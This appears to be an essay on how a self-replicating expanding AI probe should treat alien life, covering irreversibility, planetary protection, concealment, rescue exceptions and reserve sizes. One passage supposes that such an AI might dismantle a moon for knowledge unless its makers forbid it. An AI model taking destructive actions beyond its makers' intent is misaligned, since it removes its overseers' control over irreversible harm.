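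After an alarm, the machine stops whether or not it expects to learn more. Further tests are still valuable because nearly all the alarms are false, so testing would let the machine use most of the systems it had left alone. A false alarm would then delay the use of a system instead of causing the permanent loss assumed in the trigger rule.

The makers also need a rule for ending the wait. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, derived one for businesses: invest only when deferring the project costs more than the expected value of the information that waiting will bring. Suppose each further century of studying the crops costs $c$ and has a probability $h$ of revealing the truth. The machine should keep waiting as long as

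$$6h > c.$$

The machine will presumably run the most promising tests first, so $h$ falls over time. Once no remaining test is worth running, it should act on its current estimate of the odds.

### When waiting gains nothing

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that the machine has no reason to delay if it can't learn anything. The machine also gains nothing from information that couldn't change its decision. Releasing the microbe is worthwhile as long as the chance of crop damage is below one in three. A test that is right 80% of the time raises the value of waiting by 3.4, and one that is right 60% of the time raises it by 0.8. A test that is right 53% of the time adds nothing, because the machine would release the microbe whatever the result.

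In a long study of alien life, a thousand more years of the same ambiguous chemistry readings might change the machine's estimate slightly, but never enough to change its decision. Its makers should ask which results would change the decision before they order the machine to wait for them.

Waiting can also be irreversible. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that a delay may miss a window of opportunity, and that reversibility is a matter of degree. If the chance to use the microbe has probability $w$ of passing before the machine learns the truth, waiting is worth $7(1 - w)$. That still beats acting now unless $w$ is above 86%. But this assumes that missing the chance loses only the cure. In an emergency, where the inhabitants will die out without help, waiting may do more permanent damage than the microbe would.

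Sometimes the only way to learn is to act. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and give the example of oil companies that must drill exploratory wells off California to find out how much oil is there. They think it is less common in environmental decisions, since biologists can study a plant without developing its habitat. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the irreversibility effect can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

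The value of waiting depends heavily on how large the first step has to be. Suppose the machine could release the microbe on one isolated island, with a tenth of the possible crop damage, and learn the truth from the result. The expected damage from the trial is $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$, which leaves an expected value of at least 6.4, compared with 1 for releasing the microbe everywhere. If only a full release would reveal anything, the machine gains nothing by waiting. In Case A, drilling a small hole may be equivalent to the island trial.

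Dependent learning could lead an expanding AI to run destructive experiments. Dismantling one moon might teach it how to recognise life on thousands of others, and an expected-value calculation could favour doing so. Makers who object to such experiments would have to forbid them explicitly.

The argument for waiting also assumes that whoever decides later will decide well. Suppose the later decider knows the truth but picks the right option only with probability $r$. Waiting is then worth

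$$0.7 \times 10r - 0.3 \times 20(1 - r) = 13r - 6.$$

Waiting beats acting now only if $r$ is above about 54%. Below 46%, it is worse than never releasing the microbe. An unreliable decider can do more damage than an unreliable test, because the machine can ignore the test. The off-switch game makes a similar comparison for a machine that must choose whether to let a person overrule it.

The makers can't assume that a later decider will be wiser. It might be a badly copied machine or an institution whose members have forgotten why it exists. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) warns that a civilization lasting billions of years might drift so far from its original values that something very different takes its place, though he says it is unclear whether this would generally be for the better or the worse.

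### More learning can mean less caution

The choices about the moon and the microbe are both all-or-nothing. Epstein (1980) proved in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that for such choices, the prospect of better information never makes an irreversible act more attractive relative to holding back. That prospect also favours caution in some problems where the planner can choose how much to do. For example, a planner deciding how much farmland to pave for highways has reason to pave less now if they expect to learn more about the future value of farms and highways.

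Epstein then considered a person who divides a fixed amount of wealth between three periods. Before the second period, the person gets some information about how well savings will do in the third. Because spending is irreversible, the prospect of this information gives them a reason to save more now. But it also makes their future look better, because they will invest more wisely, so they can afford to spend more now.

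The person's relative risk aversion, $\alpha$, determines which effect is stronger. It measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value to them. They save more if $\alpha$ is below 1, spend more if it is above 1, and are unaffected by the information if it is exactly 1. Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that orders machinery before it learns more about prices and hires workers afterwards.

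Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied the use of a substance that may turn out to be toxic. They found that the prospect of scientific progress justifies cutting back earlier only if "prudence", the tendency to save more when the future is uncertain, is more than twice as strong as aversion to risk. For Epstein's saver, this condition holds exactly when $\alpha$ is below 1.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defended the older view. They argued that the conditions in this literature guarantee the irreversibility effect, but that the effect can also hold without them. They considered the real exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. That may be too optimistic. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* accepts that the effect fails when people are too unwilling to shift consumption between periods. For Epstein's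 saver, that means a high $\alpha$, and economists often use values of $\alpha$ above 1 to describe ordinary people.

For an expanding AI, the older result covers decisions such as whether to land, release a microbe or dismantle a moon. It is less reliable for decisions about how much of a resource to use. A machine that expects to discover better ways of recycling might use up a system's metals faster because it sees less risk of running out. If the makers want the machine to conserve resources, they should set a limit directly.

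### The cost of delay on a cosmic scale

Even if nobody is waiting for a cure, an expanding AI that delays loses the chance to reach some galaxies. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so nothing sent today, even at the speed of light, could ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon. Ord puts it 16.5 billion light-years away and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie inside it. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already outside it.

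Measured on a scale that moves with the galaxies, the horizon's radius shrinks by about one light-year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about

$$\frac{3}{16.5 \text{ billion}} \approx \frac{1}{5.5 \text{ billion}}.$$

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year. Setting out a million years late would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and setting out 100 million years late would lose about 2%. The loss becomes serious only after about a billion years, when it reaches roughly 20%. After ten billion years it is about 80%.

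Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that what matters about losing three galaxies for each year of delay is the relative loss. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the expansion even one part in five billion more likely to succeed, or improved what it achieved in each galaxy by that much.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He calculated that every second of delay loses an enormous number of potential lives, but argued that utilitarians should still put safety far ahead of speed. By his estimate, reducing the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. On Ord's figures, it would justify about 50 million years.

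These percentages are roughly the same for any travel speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. They don't apply to Barlow's probes, which travel at 1% and could reach only relatively nearby galaxies. Within the Milky Way, the stars aren't receding from one another, and the main loss from delay is wasted starlight. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, so the loss would be small for a civilization that could extract much more of their energy.

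The figures also assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. If it grows stronger, it could eventually tear galaxies apart and leave much less time to reach them. If the acceleration stops, there may be no limit to how many galaxies a civilization can eventually reach. Ord says constant dark energy fits the best estimates, but he doesn't treat it as settled.

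How much is lost by waiting also depends on what the expansion is for. Someone who doesn't mind if a star is never settled will think that almost nothing is lost. Ord suggests that a civilization that set out to fill a barren universe with life might turn to stewardship if it found that simple life was already everywhere. It would then have less reason to regret the systems it hadn't settled.

### Pausing one system or all of them

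The region inside the horizon, which Ord calls the affectable universe, has between $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$ stars. Losing three average galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second. If the machines travel at close to the speed of light and all stars are equally useful, giving up one system forever loses less than pausing the whole expansion for a thousandth of a second.

Pausing everything to protect one discovery is therefore very hard to justify. In the mining example, a living system is worth a million ordinary ones. Even a universal pause that was certain to save it would be worthwhile for a few minutes at most.

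A universal pause makes more sense if the machines would learn something that applies everywhere. In the earlier comparison, using a test that detects 99% of life instead of 90% reduced the total loss by the equivalent of 50 living systems for every billion systems visited. If each living system is worth a million ordinary ones, that is 5% of the value of the expansion. On Ord's figures, getting the better test would justify a delay of about 250 million years. The makers should develop it before launch if they can, because an order to pause can't travel faster than light and might never reach the machines at the frontier.

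Pausing at individual systems can also lead to large losses if it happens often. With a 1% false-alarm rate and permanent stops, the machines would lose 1% of all systems, which is as bad as launching 50 million years late. Follow-up tests that cleared most of the false alarms would prevent most of this loss.

Even short pauses add up if each machine finishes its survey before sending any copies onward. In Barlow's scheme, a 10,000-year wait at every stop would nearly double the time per generation and add ten million years to the time needed to cross the galaxy. If faster machines travelling between galaxies took a million years per hop, a 10,000-year wait after each hop would slow the expansion by 1% and reduce the volume it could reach by 3%. Launching 150 million years late would reduce the volume by the same amount.

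The machine can avoid most of this by building copies elsewhere in the system while it studies the moon. But sending a copy onward is also hard to reverse, especially if the copy travels at nearly the speed of light. If the machine finds life on a world that its instruments had judged lifeless, it should stop both mining and copying itself, because every copy would carry the same faulty test.

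## Is it possible, and right, only to watch?

A machine that has stopped mining and copying itself can still study what it found. But the makers have to turn *observe only* into rules for particular activities. The rules for the ocean moon in Case A will differ from those for the pre-industrial society in Case B:

| Activity | Case A: possible microbes | Case B: pre-industrial society |
|---|---|---|
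| Watching from space | From any orbit that won't decay into a crash | With small, dark probes that the inhabitants can't see |
| Sampling | Material the moon has already thrown into space, such as spray from a geyser | Gas and dust that have already left the planet |
| Landing | Only with sterile equipment, once remote study has little more to offer | None |
| Concealment | No need to hide from microbes, but no lasting debris either | From arrival |
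| Using lifeless bodies nearby | Yes, if no debris can reach the moon | Yes, far from the planet and out of sight |

A local halt would forbid some or all of the mining in the last row.

### Rules that space agencies already follow

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping spacecraft from carrying life between worlds. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmful contamination when they explore, and the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes a voluntary policy on how to comply. In the current version, COSPAR (2026) sorts missions into five categories:

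- **Category I:** missions to places of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io.
- **Category II:** missions to places of interest where contamination is unlikely to spoil later research, such as Venus.
- **Category III:** flybys and orbiters of places where it could well do so, such as Mars.
- **Category IV:** landers on those same places.
- **Category V:** missions that bring samples back to Earth.

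Missions to icy worlds now fall into Category III or IV unless the team can justify Category II. The team must show that the mission has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance, over 1,000 years, of putting a living Earth organism anywhere warmer than −28°C, the temperature below which no known Earth organism can reproduce. NASA set a similar limit for its Europa Clipper spacecraft. According to the *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2024), a single living microbe in liquid water counts as contamination.

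These rules would suit Case A fairly well, but an expanding AI would need stricter ones. The limit applies to each mission, which is reasonable when agencies send only a few. An AI that stays for a thousand years might land 1,000 times. If every landing only just meets the limit, the chance of contaminating the moon at least once is about 10% after 1,000 landings and 63% after 10,000. The AI's makers should therefore set a single limit for the whole stay.

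They should also drop the 1,000-year cutoff. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions* (2012) explains that contamination rules can aim to protect alien life or scientific results, and that COSPAR and NASA chose to protect the results. COSPAR states that its policy doesn't protect other worlds for their own sake. On Jupiter's moon Ganymede, for example, researchers calculated that wreckage from a crash would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice warm enough for Earth life. That delay is long enough for Category II, but contamination 7,000 years from now could still kill anything living there.

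The agencies have also planned much more for searching for life than for finding it. Steven Dick, a former NASA chief historian, pointed out in Scientific American's *Astroethics and Cosmocentrism* that no guidance exists on what to do if someone finds microbes. COSPAR's policy requires laboratories that find something alive in a returned sample to keep it sealed or sterilise it, but that rule is meant to protect Earth, not the organisms.

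Microbes from Earth may be the smaller danger, because a machine that an earlier machine built from asteroid metal is probably sterile. But it could pick up life on one world and carry it to the next, and the −28°C limit would be no guide to where such organisms could grow. COSPAR requires missions that return risky samples to "break the chain of contact", so that nothing from the other world reaches Earth unless it is sterilised or sealed in. An expanding AI could follow a stricter version of this rule by never sending equipment that has touched a living world to another system.

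### Hiding from a society

The closest thing to a precedent for Case B is a speculation about Earth. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the radio astronomer John Ball suggested that intelligent aliens may be almost everywhere and may have set humanity aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo. He predicted that we would never find them, because they don't want to be found and have the technology to ensure it (quoted in Nielsen, *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, 2015).

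The silence of the sky isn't evidence for the zoo hypothesis, since it would be just as silent if nobody were there. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) sets deliberate concealment aside as untestable. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (Forgan, 2011) argues that the hypothesis needs one early civilization to dominate the whole galaxy, which is improbable. In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026), Crawford suspects that technological species are rare and sees no reason why many civilizations would all keep the same rules. The objection about shared rules is weaker against a policy for one maker's machines, because they all start with the same instructions.

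The zoo hypothesis is a useful model for *Observe only* because Ball and the critics have worked out what a zoo would require. Ball's note *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, revised in 2004, distinguishes discreet study from "dabbling" in our affairs and from using us as a laboratory experiment. *Observe only* permits just the discreet study.

The keepers would also have to start hiding before intelligent life evolved. *Why SETI Will Fail* (2019) points out that aliens who arrived long ago would have had no reason to hide from dinosaurs, so they would have been in plain sight by the time humans evolved. The probe in Steve Watson's blog post *A Plan of Operations for a Von Neumann – Bracewell Probe* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving no recognisable trace even in a system without intelligent life, because some may evolve later.

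The probe sets up its industry in the outer system and retreats as the inhabitants get better at detecting it. While they have only their own senses, it can watch from low orbit. Once they can notice objects in orbit, it hides inside asteroids and watches as they fly by. In the last stage, it moves all its industry out of the inner system and disguises the asteroids' orbits so that nobody can trace them to a common origin.

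Low orbit is riskier than Watson suggests, because people without telescopes can see a large satellite reflecting sunlight after dusk. The plan also protects the probe's secrecy better than it protects life, since Watson would allow construction on the surface of a planet with life but no intelligence, and sets no standard for sterilisation. Makers who adopted the plan would also need something like COSPAR's limits.

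Arriving unseen should be fairly easy in Case B. If one of Barlow's ten-million-tonne machines brakes from 1% of the speed of light over ten years, it loses energy at a rate of about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ watts. Even if all that energy became visible light, the machine would be about 2,000 times too faint for the naked eye at 100 times the Earth–Sun distance. At twice the Earth–Sun distance, the inhabitants could just see it as a new star. A 30-centimetre telescope would reveal the more distant machine, so within a few centuries the society might be able to see new probes leaving.

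Discovering the machine could change the inhabitants' society even if it never sent them a message. *Xenology* says that knowing a thing can be done is more than half the work of doing it. It also describes a hypothesis, named after Sebastian von Hoerner, that learning of one long-lived civilization might help others last. But the inhabitants might also worship a crashed probe or go to war over it.

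The makers should also expect concealment to fail eventually. Crawford describes how a star's light pushes micron-sized specks of industrial debris into interstellar space. These specks could drift into the solar system even if aliens had quarantined it, and we might one day find unusual alloys in lunar soil. The inhabitants in Case B could find the machine's debris in the same way.

### The case for leaving them alone

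The simplest argument for watching is that the machine doesn't know what its actions would do. After a 2019 workshop on first contact, Smith and Traphagan wrote *First, Do Nothing*, a protocol for human crews who are too far from Earth to ask for advice when they meet aliens. They compare the crew to a doctor who has little idea how to treat a patient and might make things worse. They recommend that the crew do as little as possible and leave anything more active to a second contact, after experts at home have studied the first.

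Smith and Traphagan worry mainly that a blunder could endanger humanity, but a pre-industrial society poses no such threat. The machine's ignorance about the inhabitants is still a good reason for caution. Watson's *Pseudo-Ethics of a Bracewell Lurker* (2026) replies that some uncertainty will always remain, so if uncertainty alone ruled out contact, nobody could ever contact anyone. The argument from ignorance therefore supports a long period of study and weakens as the machine learns, but it keeps some force because even a thousand years of watching can't show how the inhabitants would react to contact.

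People also point to the harm done when technologically stronger societies met weaker ones on Earth. Watson attributes that harm to conquest, competition for resources and forced religion, none of which a message involves. Watson notes that the Islamic world and later Christian Europe took up Greek learning without anyone harming them.

Centauri Dreams' *Cultural Diffusion and SETI* (2013) gives less comforting examples. Some Pacific islanders built wooden radios and runways, hoping to attract Western cargo. In South Africa, the Xhosa killed the cattle they lived on after misunderstanding missionary teachings, and a hundred thousand people began to starve. The Xhosa were also losing land to British colonists and cattle to an imported disease, so this isn't a clean counterexample. But it suggests that a misunderstood idea can be deadly to people already under strain, and that a machine would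 have trouble predicting how such people would understand an idea.

Another argument appeals to self-determination, the idea that the inhabitants should shape their own history. Watson answers that contact infringes this only if it involves compulsion. If the machine merely asks to talk, the inhabitants can refuse, and accepting shows that they prefer to talk. If they send conflicting answers, the machine should wait until they agree.

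Watson is right that an offer the inhabitants can refuse isn't coercion, but the offer itself reveals that the machine exists, and they can't refuse to learn that. There is also no single society to give an answer. In Case B, one kingdom might accept, and people on another continent who have never heard of it would also live with the results. Watson also concedes that the inhabitants might later decide they had been in no position to judge the offer, so the machine must first assess whether they are competent to accept it, which would be hard to do without ever having spoken to them.

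The last argument is that independent development is valuable in itself. Watson gives several versions. Societies that develop separately may find ways of living that nobody else would have thought of, and an observer who interferes can no longer tell how they would have developed alone. A harsher version, which Watson calls "hygiene", is that a society that cannot solve its own problems may fail again later or become a danger to its neighbours.

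Watson objects that withholding help reveals a preference. If the machine could prevent a harm by giving something up and doesn't, it must prefer keeping that thing to preventing the harm. In pre-industrial societies on Earth, roughly half of all children died before adulthood. If the inhabitants of Case B learned that a machine had watched their children die at a similar rate for centuries to keep its data clean, they would have good reason to see it as hostile.

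The objection is strong against a machine that withholds help for the sake of its data. It is weaker against one that withholds help because it might make things worse, as with the cure in the last section that might also have destroyed the crops. A doctor can hold back an untested drug without wanting the patient to stay sick. The machine's inaction is hard to defend only when it is confident that its help would work and have few other effects.

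### An asteroid on its way

Suppose the machine in Case B discovers that an asteroid ten kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, will hit the planet in a hundred years. The impact will kill all the inhabitants, who have no way to stop it or even see it coming.

The machine can prevent this with a very small push. A change in speed of four millimetres per second, acting for a century, moves the asteroid by

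$$0.004 \text{ m/s} \times 3.16 \times 10^9 \text{ s} \approx 12{,}600 \text{ km},$$

which is about the diameter of Earth. With only one year's warning, it would need to be a hundred times as large. Watson's plan already assumes that the probe can move asteroids. To find out how close it can safely get to an industrial society, the probe sends several of them past the inhabited planet and watches for a response. A machine that can do that can also steer one away.

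Inaction is the irreversible choice here, because if the asteroid hits, nobody will be left to study, contact or leave alone. If it misses, the machine can go back to watching and still has every option it had before. So the value of keeping options open, which is usually a reason to hold back, is in this case a reason to push the asteroid off course.

The other arguments for watching fail too. If the machine deflects the asteroid, the inhabitants' lives will go on as before, so its ignorance about them matters little. Letting them die would end both their self-determination and their contribution to the variety of cultures. The hygiene argument fails because surviving the asteroid depends only on whether the inhabitants have had time to invent rockets, and humanity would have failed that test in 1900.

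A strict non-interventionist might reply that humans exist only because nobody deflected the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and that another species might likewise evolve if the inhabitants died. But the inhabitants are already alive, and letting them die would sacrifice them for a species that might never evolve.

*Observe only* should therefore allow a rescue, but a narrow one. The machine may intervene if all three of these conditions hold:

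1. **The loss is certain and total.** Without help, the whole society will die, and it can't save itself.
2. **The remedy is small and concealed.** It acts on the threat rather than on the inhabitants, and they won't notice it.
3. **It leaves no lasting control.** The machine finishes the job and returns to watching.

The machine should make certain of an impact well before the asteroid is close, because deflecting it early takes a much smaller push. To do so, it could land a beacon on the asteroid and track it until the remaining doubt is negligible. It must also check that the new orbit doesn't lead to a collision later.

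### A war and a slow extinction

Suppose the society has survived for several more centuries, built nuclear weapons and come close to using them. The machine could secretly disable the missiles.

The rescue fails the first condition because the machine can't be certain that the war will happen or that it would kill everyone. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false, but an alien observer might have expected him to report an attack. The rescue also fails the second condition because it acts directly on what the inhabitants are doing, and each side might blame the other for the sabotage and then attack. It fails the third because the inhabitants could rebuild the missiles, so the machine would have to keep disabling them.

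Preventing the war would take continuing control over the society, which is a better reason to refuse than the war being self-inflicted. That alone would not be enough, because most of the people the war would kill, including all the children, had no part in starting it, and to them a missile is as much an outside threat as an asteroid. A hard case remains if one faulty sensor is about to start the final war and the machine could quietly correct it. The exception would forbid the correction unless the machine was sure of the outcome, and that might sometimes be the wrong answer. But if its makers loosened the condition, the machine would intervene in every crisis that looked bad enough.

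In the case of the slow extinction, the machine should keep watching for now. The planet is gradually losing its water, and its last inhabitants would die in about 20,000 years. The loss would be total, but it isn't certain. Humans went from the first farms to spacecraft in roughly half that time, so the inhabitants might learn to save themselves. The remedy would also be large and long-lasting, since the machine would have to steer icy comets to the planet for thousands of years. The machine has to make this choice itself, because a reply from Earth would take 40,000 years.

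If the inhabitants still have no solution near the end, a machine following the narrow exception would watch them die when it might have saved them. It could at least preserve something of them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes probes that would carry genomes, embryos and cultural archives. Such a record might allow someone to restore the species one day, though that would be little comfort to the people dying.

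It would be better for the machine to reveal itself and offer help. Secrecy is meant to protect the society's future, and by then almost none of that future would be left. Watson's point about refusal also applies most strongly here, because the inhabitants could decide for themselves whether depending on a machine is better than dying out. The makers would have to give the machine a separate permission to do this, limited to cases where the inhabitants would otherwise be certain to die out. The machine would also have to make the offer while there was still time to act on it.

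### When to stop hiding

Outside an emergency, Watson thinks hiding is pointless once a society is about to launch its own interstellar probes, has begun searching for alien signals or has detected the probe. In the second part of the plan, the probe signals only after it has learned enough to communicate well and has judged the risks to humanity, the society and itself acceptable.

Detection is the clearest of these conditions. Once the inhabitants have found the machine, further hiding can't preserve their isolation, and it gives them a reason to distrust whatever the machine says later. Waiting until they launch interstellar probes is late, since by then they may encounter related machines anyway.

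If aliens are searching for signals, that is the closest they come to consenting to contact, because people who search want to know whether anyone is there. But the searchers may be a handful of astronomers, and others of their kind may disagree with them. On Earth, some people who accept listening want to ban sending messages. The machine's first signal should therefore be easy to ignore. Bracewell's echo would be suitable, because only people already listening for radio signals would notice it, and they could decline the conversation by not sending it back.

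## How much expansion would have to stop?

An AI that only watches a living moon may still mine the next moon and settle every star system it can reach. A local halt limits this by barring expansion within a reserve that includes the living world. How much expansion the AI gives up depends mostly on the size of the reserve, which could cover only that world, its star system, the neighbouring systems, or all the space its inhabitants might one day settle.

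### From one moon to a hundred light-years

The smallest reserve is the planet or moon where the life is found. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) reviews proposals for protecting other worlds and finds that, under the conservationist ones, people owe care to a whole planet or moon because its life belongs to it.

But a world can depend on its neighbours. Jupiter's moon Europa probably has a liquid ocean because Jupiter's gravity keeps flexing it, and the flexing continues only because the moons Io and Ganymede keep Europa's orbit slightly stretched. A machine that left Europa alone but dismantled those two moons for metal could eventually freeze Europa's ocean.

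That is a good reason to reserve the whole system, but a softer rule would allow some mining. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) proposes leaving seven-eighths of the Solar System as wilderness, though not seven-eighths of every object in it. An expanding AI could spare the living world and whatever keeps it habitable, and use at most an eighth of the rest. It would need to plan early for stopping at that limit, because an industry that doubles its consumption every 20 years goes from using an eighth to using everything in 60 years.

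*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* suggests that ethical probes might observe living worlds without landing and use airless bodies instead. That rule works for most asteroids but could go badly wrong in Case A, because an ocean moon may have almost no air. Europa has only a trace of air, and probably has more water than Earth. A safer rule would allow only bodies that are small, dry and frozen all the way through.

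A stricter proposal would limit the machine to a small outpost in any system that has life or might produce it. The outpost would be large enough to guard the system but would use almost none of its resources. On this view, expanders are either good explorers, who keep such outposts, or evil ones, who strip the system for their own ends, with no stable position in between. One reply is that an expander could use systems with no life or only simple life, and protect those where complex life has evolved. If complex life is rare, the expander would give up very little and still have plenty of preserves to study.

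Earth would have failed that test for more than four-fifths of the time it has had life, because for roughly three billion years it had only microbes and other simple organisms. A machine that arrived then would have taken the planet apart. It would be better to base the size of the reserve on how complex the life is. Microbes would get their world and whatever keeps it habitable, complex life would get its whole star system, and a society like the one in Case B would also get some neighbouring systems, to keep the machine's industry at a distance and give the inhabitants somewhere to go.

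### Untouched but enclosed

Suppose the machine in Case B reserves only the society's home system. It never lands there and harms nobody, but its copies settle all the other stars, so when the inhabitants build a starship, they have no unsettled system left to go to.

The astronomer Ćirković considers the same fate for humans in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. Humans who stay on Earth while friendly aliens settle the galaxy might survive in a kind of zoo or preserve. Ćirković counts this as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential, even though nobody dies. He concedes in a footnote that the outcome might be highly desirable to someone who doesn't judge it by humanity's interests alone, since the galaxy would be peaceful and prosperous. Even so, if the AI's makers would hate to be enclosed, they have a reason not to enclose others.

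A larger reserve only postpones the problem, because a society that can build expanding machines could settle the whole galaxy. A reserve reaching 100 light-years in every direction would contain about 9,800 star systems, or about one forty-millionth of the galaxy, and a society expanding at the pace of Barlow's probes would reach its edge in 11,000 years. If the makers reserved everything the inhabitants might one day settle, the expansion would have to stop at the first inhabited planet.

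The machine could instead settle the neighbouring systems reversibly. It would use the starlight, which would otherwise go to waste, leave the planets intact, and withdraw if the inhabitants arrived. The machine would give up much less than if it left the systems empty, and the inhabitants would keep most of their future options. But unlike an empty reserve, this plan depends on the machine keeping its promise to leave systems that it may have occupied for millions of years.

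### What the reserves add up to

*The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era* (2021) lists 339 systems within 10 parsecs, or 32.6 light-years, of the Sun. That is about 0.0023 per cubic light-year, so a reserve with a radius of $r$ light-years holds

$$N = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi r^3 \times 0.0023$$

systems. Let $f$ be the fraction of systems that get a reserve. If the reserves never overlapped, they would take a share $fN$ of all systems. Since they do overlap, a system stays open to settlement only if there is no protected world within $r$ light-years of it. If protected worlds are scattered at random, the chance of that is $e^{-fN}$, and the share that the reserves take is

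$$1 - e^{-fN}.$$

| Reserve around each protected world | 1 system in 10,000 protected | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own system | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 10 light-years (10 systems) | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| 100 light-years (9,800 systems) | 62% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 300 light-years (260,000 systems) | almost 100% | 23% | 0.03% |

*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) uses a higher density of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light-year. A 100-light-year reserve would then hold about 17,000 systems, and the 1% and 62% in the table would rise to 1.7% and 81%. Nearer the centre of the galaxy, where stars are closer together, a reserve of the same radius would hold even more systems.

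Doubling a reserve's radius multiplies the number of systems inside it by eight, so the makers should be much more careful about the radius than about whether to have a reserve at all. The kind of life they protect matters just as much. Suppose one system in 10,000 has life, and one living world in 1,000 has sentient creatures. Reserves with a radius of 100 light-years would cover 62% of all systems if they surrounded every living world, but 0.1% if they surrounded only the worlds with sentient creatures.

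In the earlier mining example, the makers valued a living system as much as a million ordinary ones. By that measure, the systems given up for a reserve with a radius of 100 light-years are worth about 1% as much as the life it protects. Once the radius passes about 470 light-years, they are worth more than the life.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle to expansion than life itself. The test in that example gives a false alarm in 1% of lifeless systems. If every alarm created a 100-light-year reserve, the average system would be inside about 98 reserves and expansion would stop. This supports the earlier suggestion of waiting for three independent signs of life before extending a reserve beyond the system where they were found.

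Reserves also delay expansion into the space behind them. Barlow's probes travel up to 100 light-years at a time, so they would have to go around a reserve that is 200 light-years across. The frontier would reach a system just behind the reserve roughly 6,300 years late. But the frontier closes up again on the far side, and 900 light-years further on the delay is only about 550 years. That hardly matters when crossing the galaxy takes ten million years.

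### Would a greedier rival win?

The arithmetic so far assumes that nobody else is expanding. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who want different things, act independently and can claim any empty system by getting there first. Colonists who stop for longer than necessary fall behind, and others take the next empty system. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier are the ones who value whatever keeps them there. At the very edge, only one of the seeds launched from each system survives, on average, to settle another.

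*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* extends this to civilizations. Those that care most about expanding get the most territory, and those that dislike, say, "space pollution" get less. The post argues that selection is much stronger within a civilization than between civilizations, unless the civilization fixes its values early. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the speaker adds that some rivals would be impossible to bargain with. Two sides that both want to use a galaxy for something can agree not to burn it up racing each other, but a "locust" that only wants to grow as fast as possible has no reason to agree.

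Settlers have to spare a living moon when they reach it, so they can't leave reserves until after the race to expand. This is a problem for the standard answer to this worry, which is that a civilization with good values can expand as fast as a greedy one and act on its values afterwards. The post on grabby values cites Carl Shulman's argument that settlers who want to fill the universe with happy people would be nearly as competitive as locusts, but those settlers can wait until the race is over to build their happy cities.

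Suppose a fraction $s$ of a colony's seeds arrive at systems they aren't allowed to use. To make up for this, the colony has to launch $1/(1-s)$ times as many seeds. If its output grows at a rate $g$, that takes about $s/g$ extra years. For a colony that doubles its output every century, $g$ is about 0.7% a year. If one system in a million is off limits, the colony has to wait an extra 76 minutes per generation. If false alarms close 1% of systems, it has to wait about an extra year and a half per generation, and a generation lasts 11,000 years in Barlow's scheme.

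Over the 1,000 generations it takes to cross the galaxy, a rival that ignored all the alarms would gain about 1,500 years. Chance would probably matter more. If the building time at each stop typically varied by a century either way, two otherwise identical lines of machines would end up thousands of years apart. In Hanson's own model, even the fastest colonists leave some systems untouched as they look for resources that allow rapid growth, so skipping a few stars does not make a colonist fall behind.

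Giving up resources could still be a disadvantage. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place and know each other's plans. The group with more resources takes everything, because it can send a faster probe to every target. But having slightly fewer resources reduces speed very little. With 1% less energy, a probe that would have travelled at 87% of the speed of light is 0.17% slower, and one that would have travelled at 99.5% is only 0.009% slower. Dust and radiation also limit how fast probes can travel, and once both groups reach that limit, neither has an advantage.

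Sandberg finds that the fuel needed to reach the highest feasible speeds is a very small part of the resources within reach, and rejects the idea that large-scale settlement would necessarily waste much of those resources. Even if reserves put 62% of systems off limits, a machine could gather the same amount of energy from a region about 40% wider. The extra distance would delay the machine but not permanently limit it to a lower speed.

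The main danger for a large reserve is that a rival will take it. Colonists who follow Hanson's rule of first arrival would consider the 9,800 empty systems and the living world in the middle open to settlement. Even if expanding civilizations rarely meet, an unguarded reserve protects life only from the machine that declared it. This is a good argument for the small outposts, which could at least warn the rest of the machines.

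In his later essay *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says that whether restrained or greedy settlers prevail depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. That favours copies of a single machine, because they share the same instructions.

### The case for staying home

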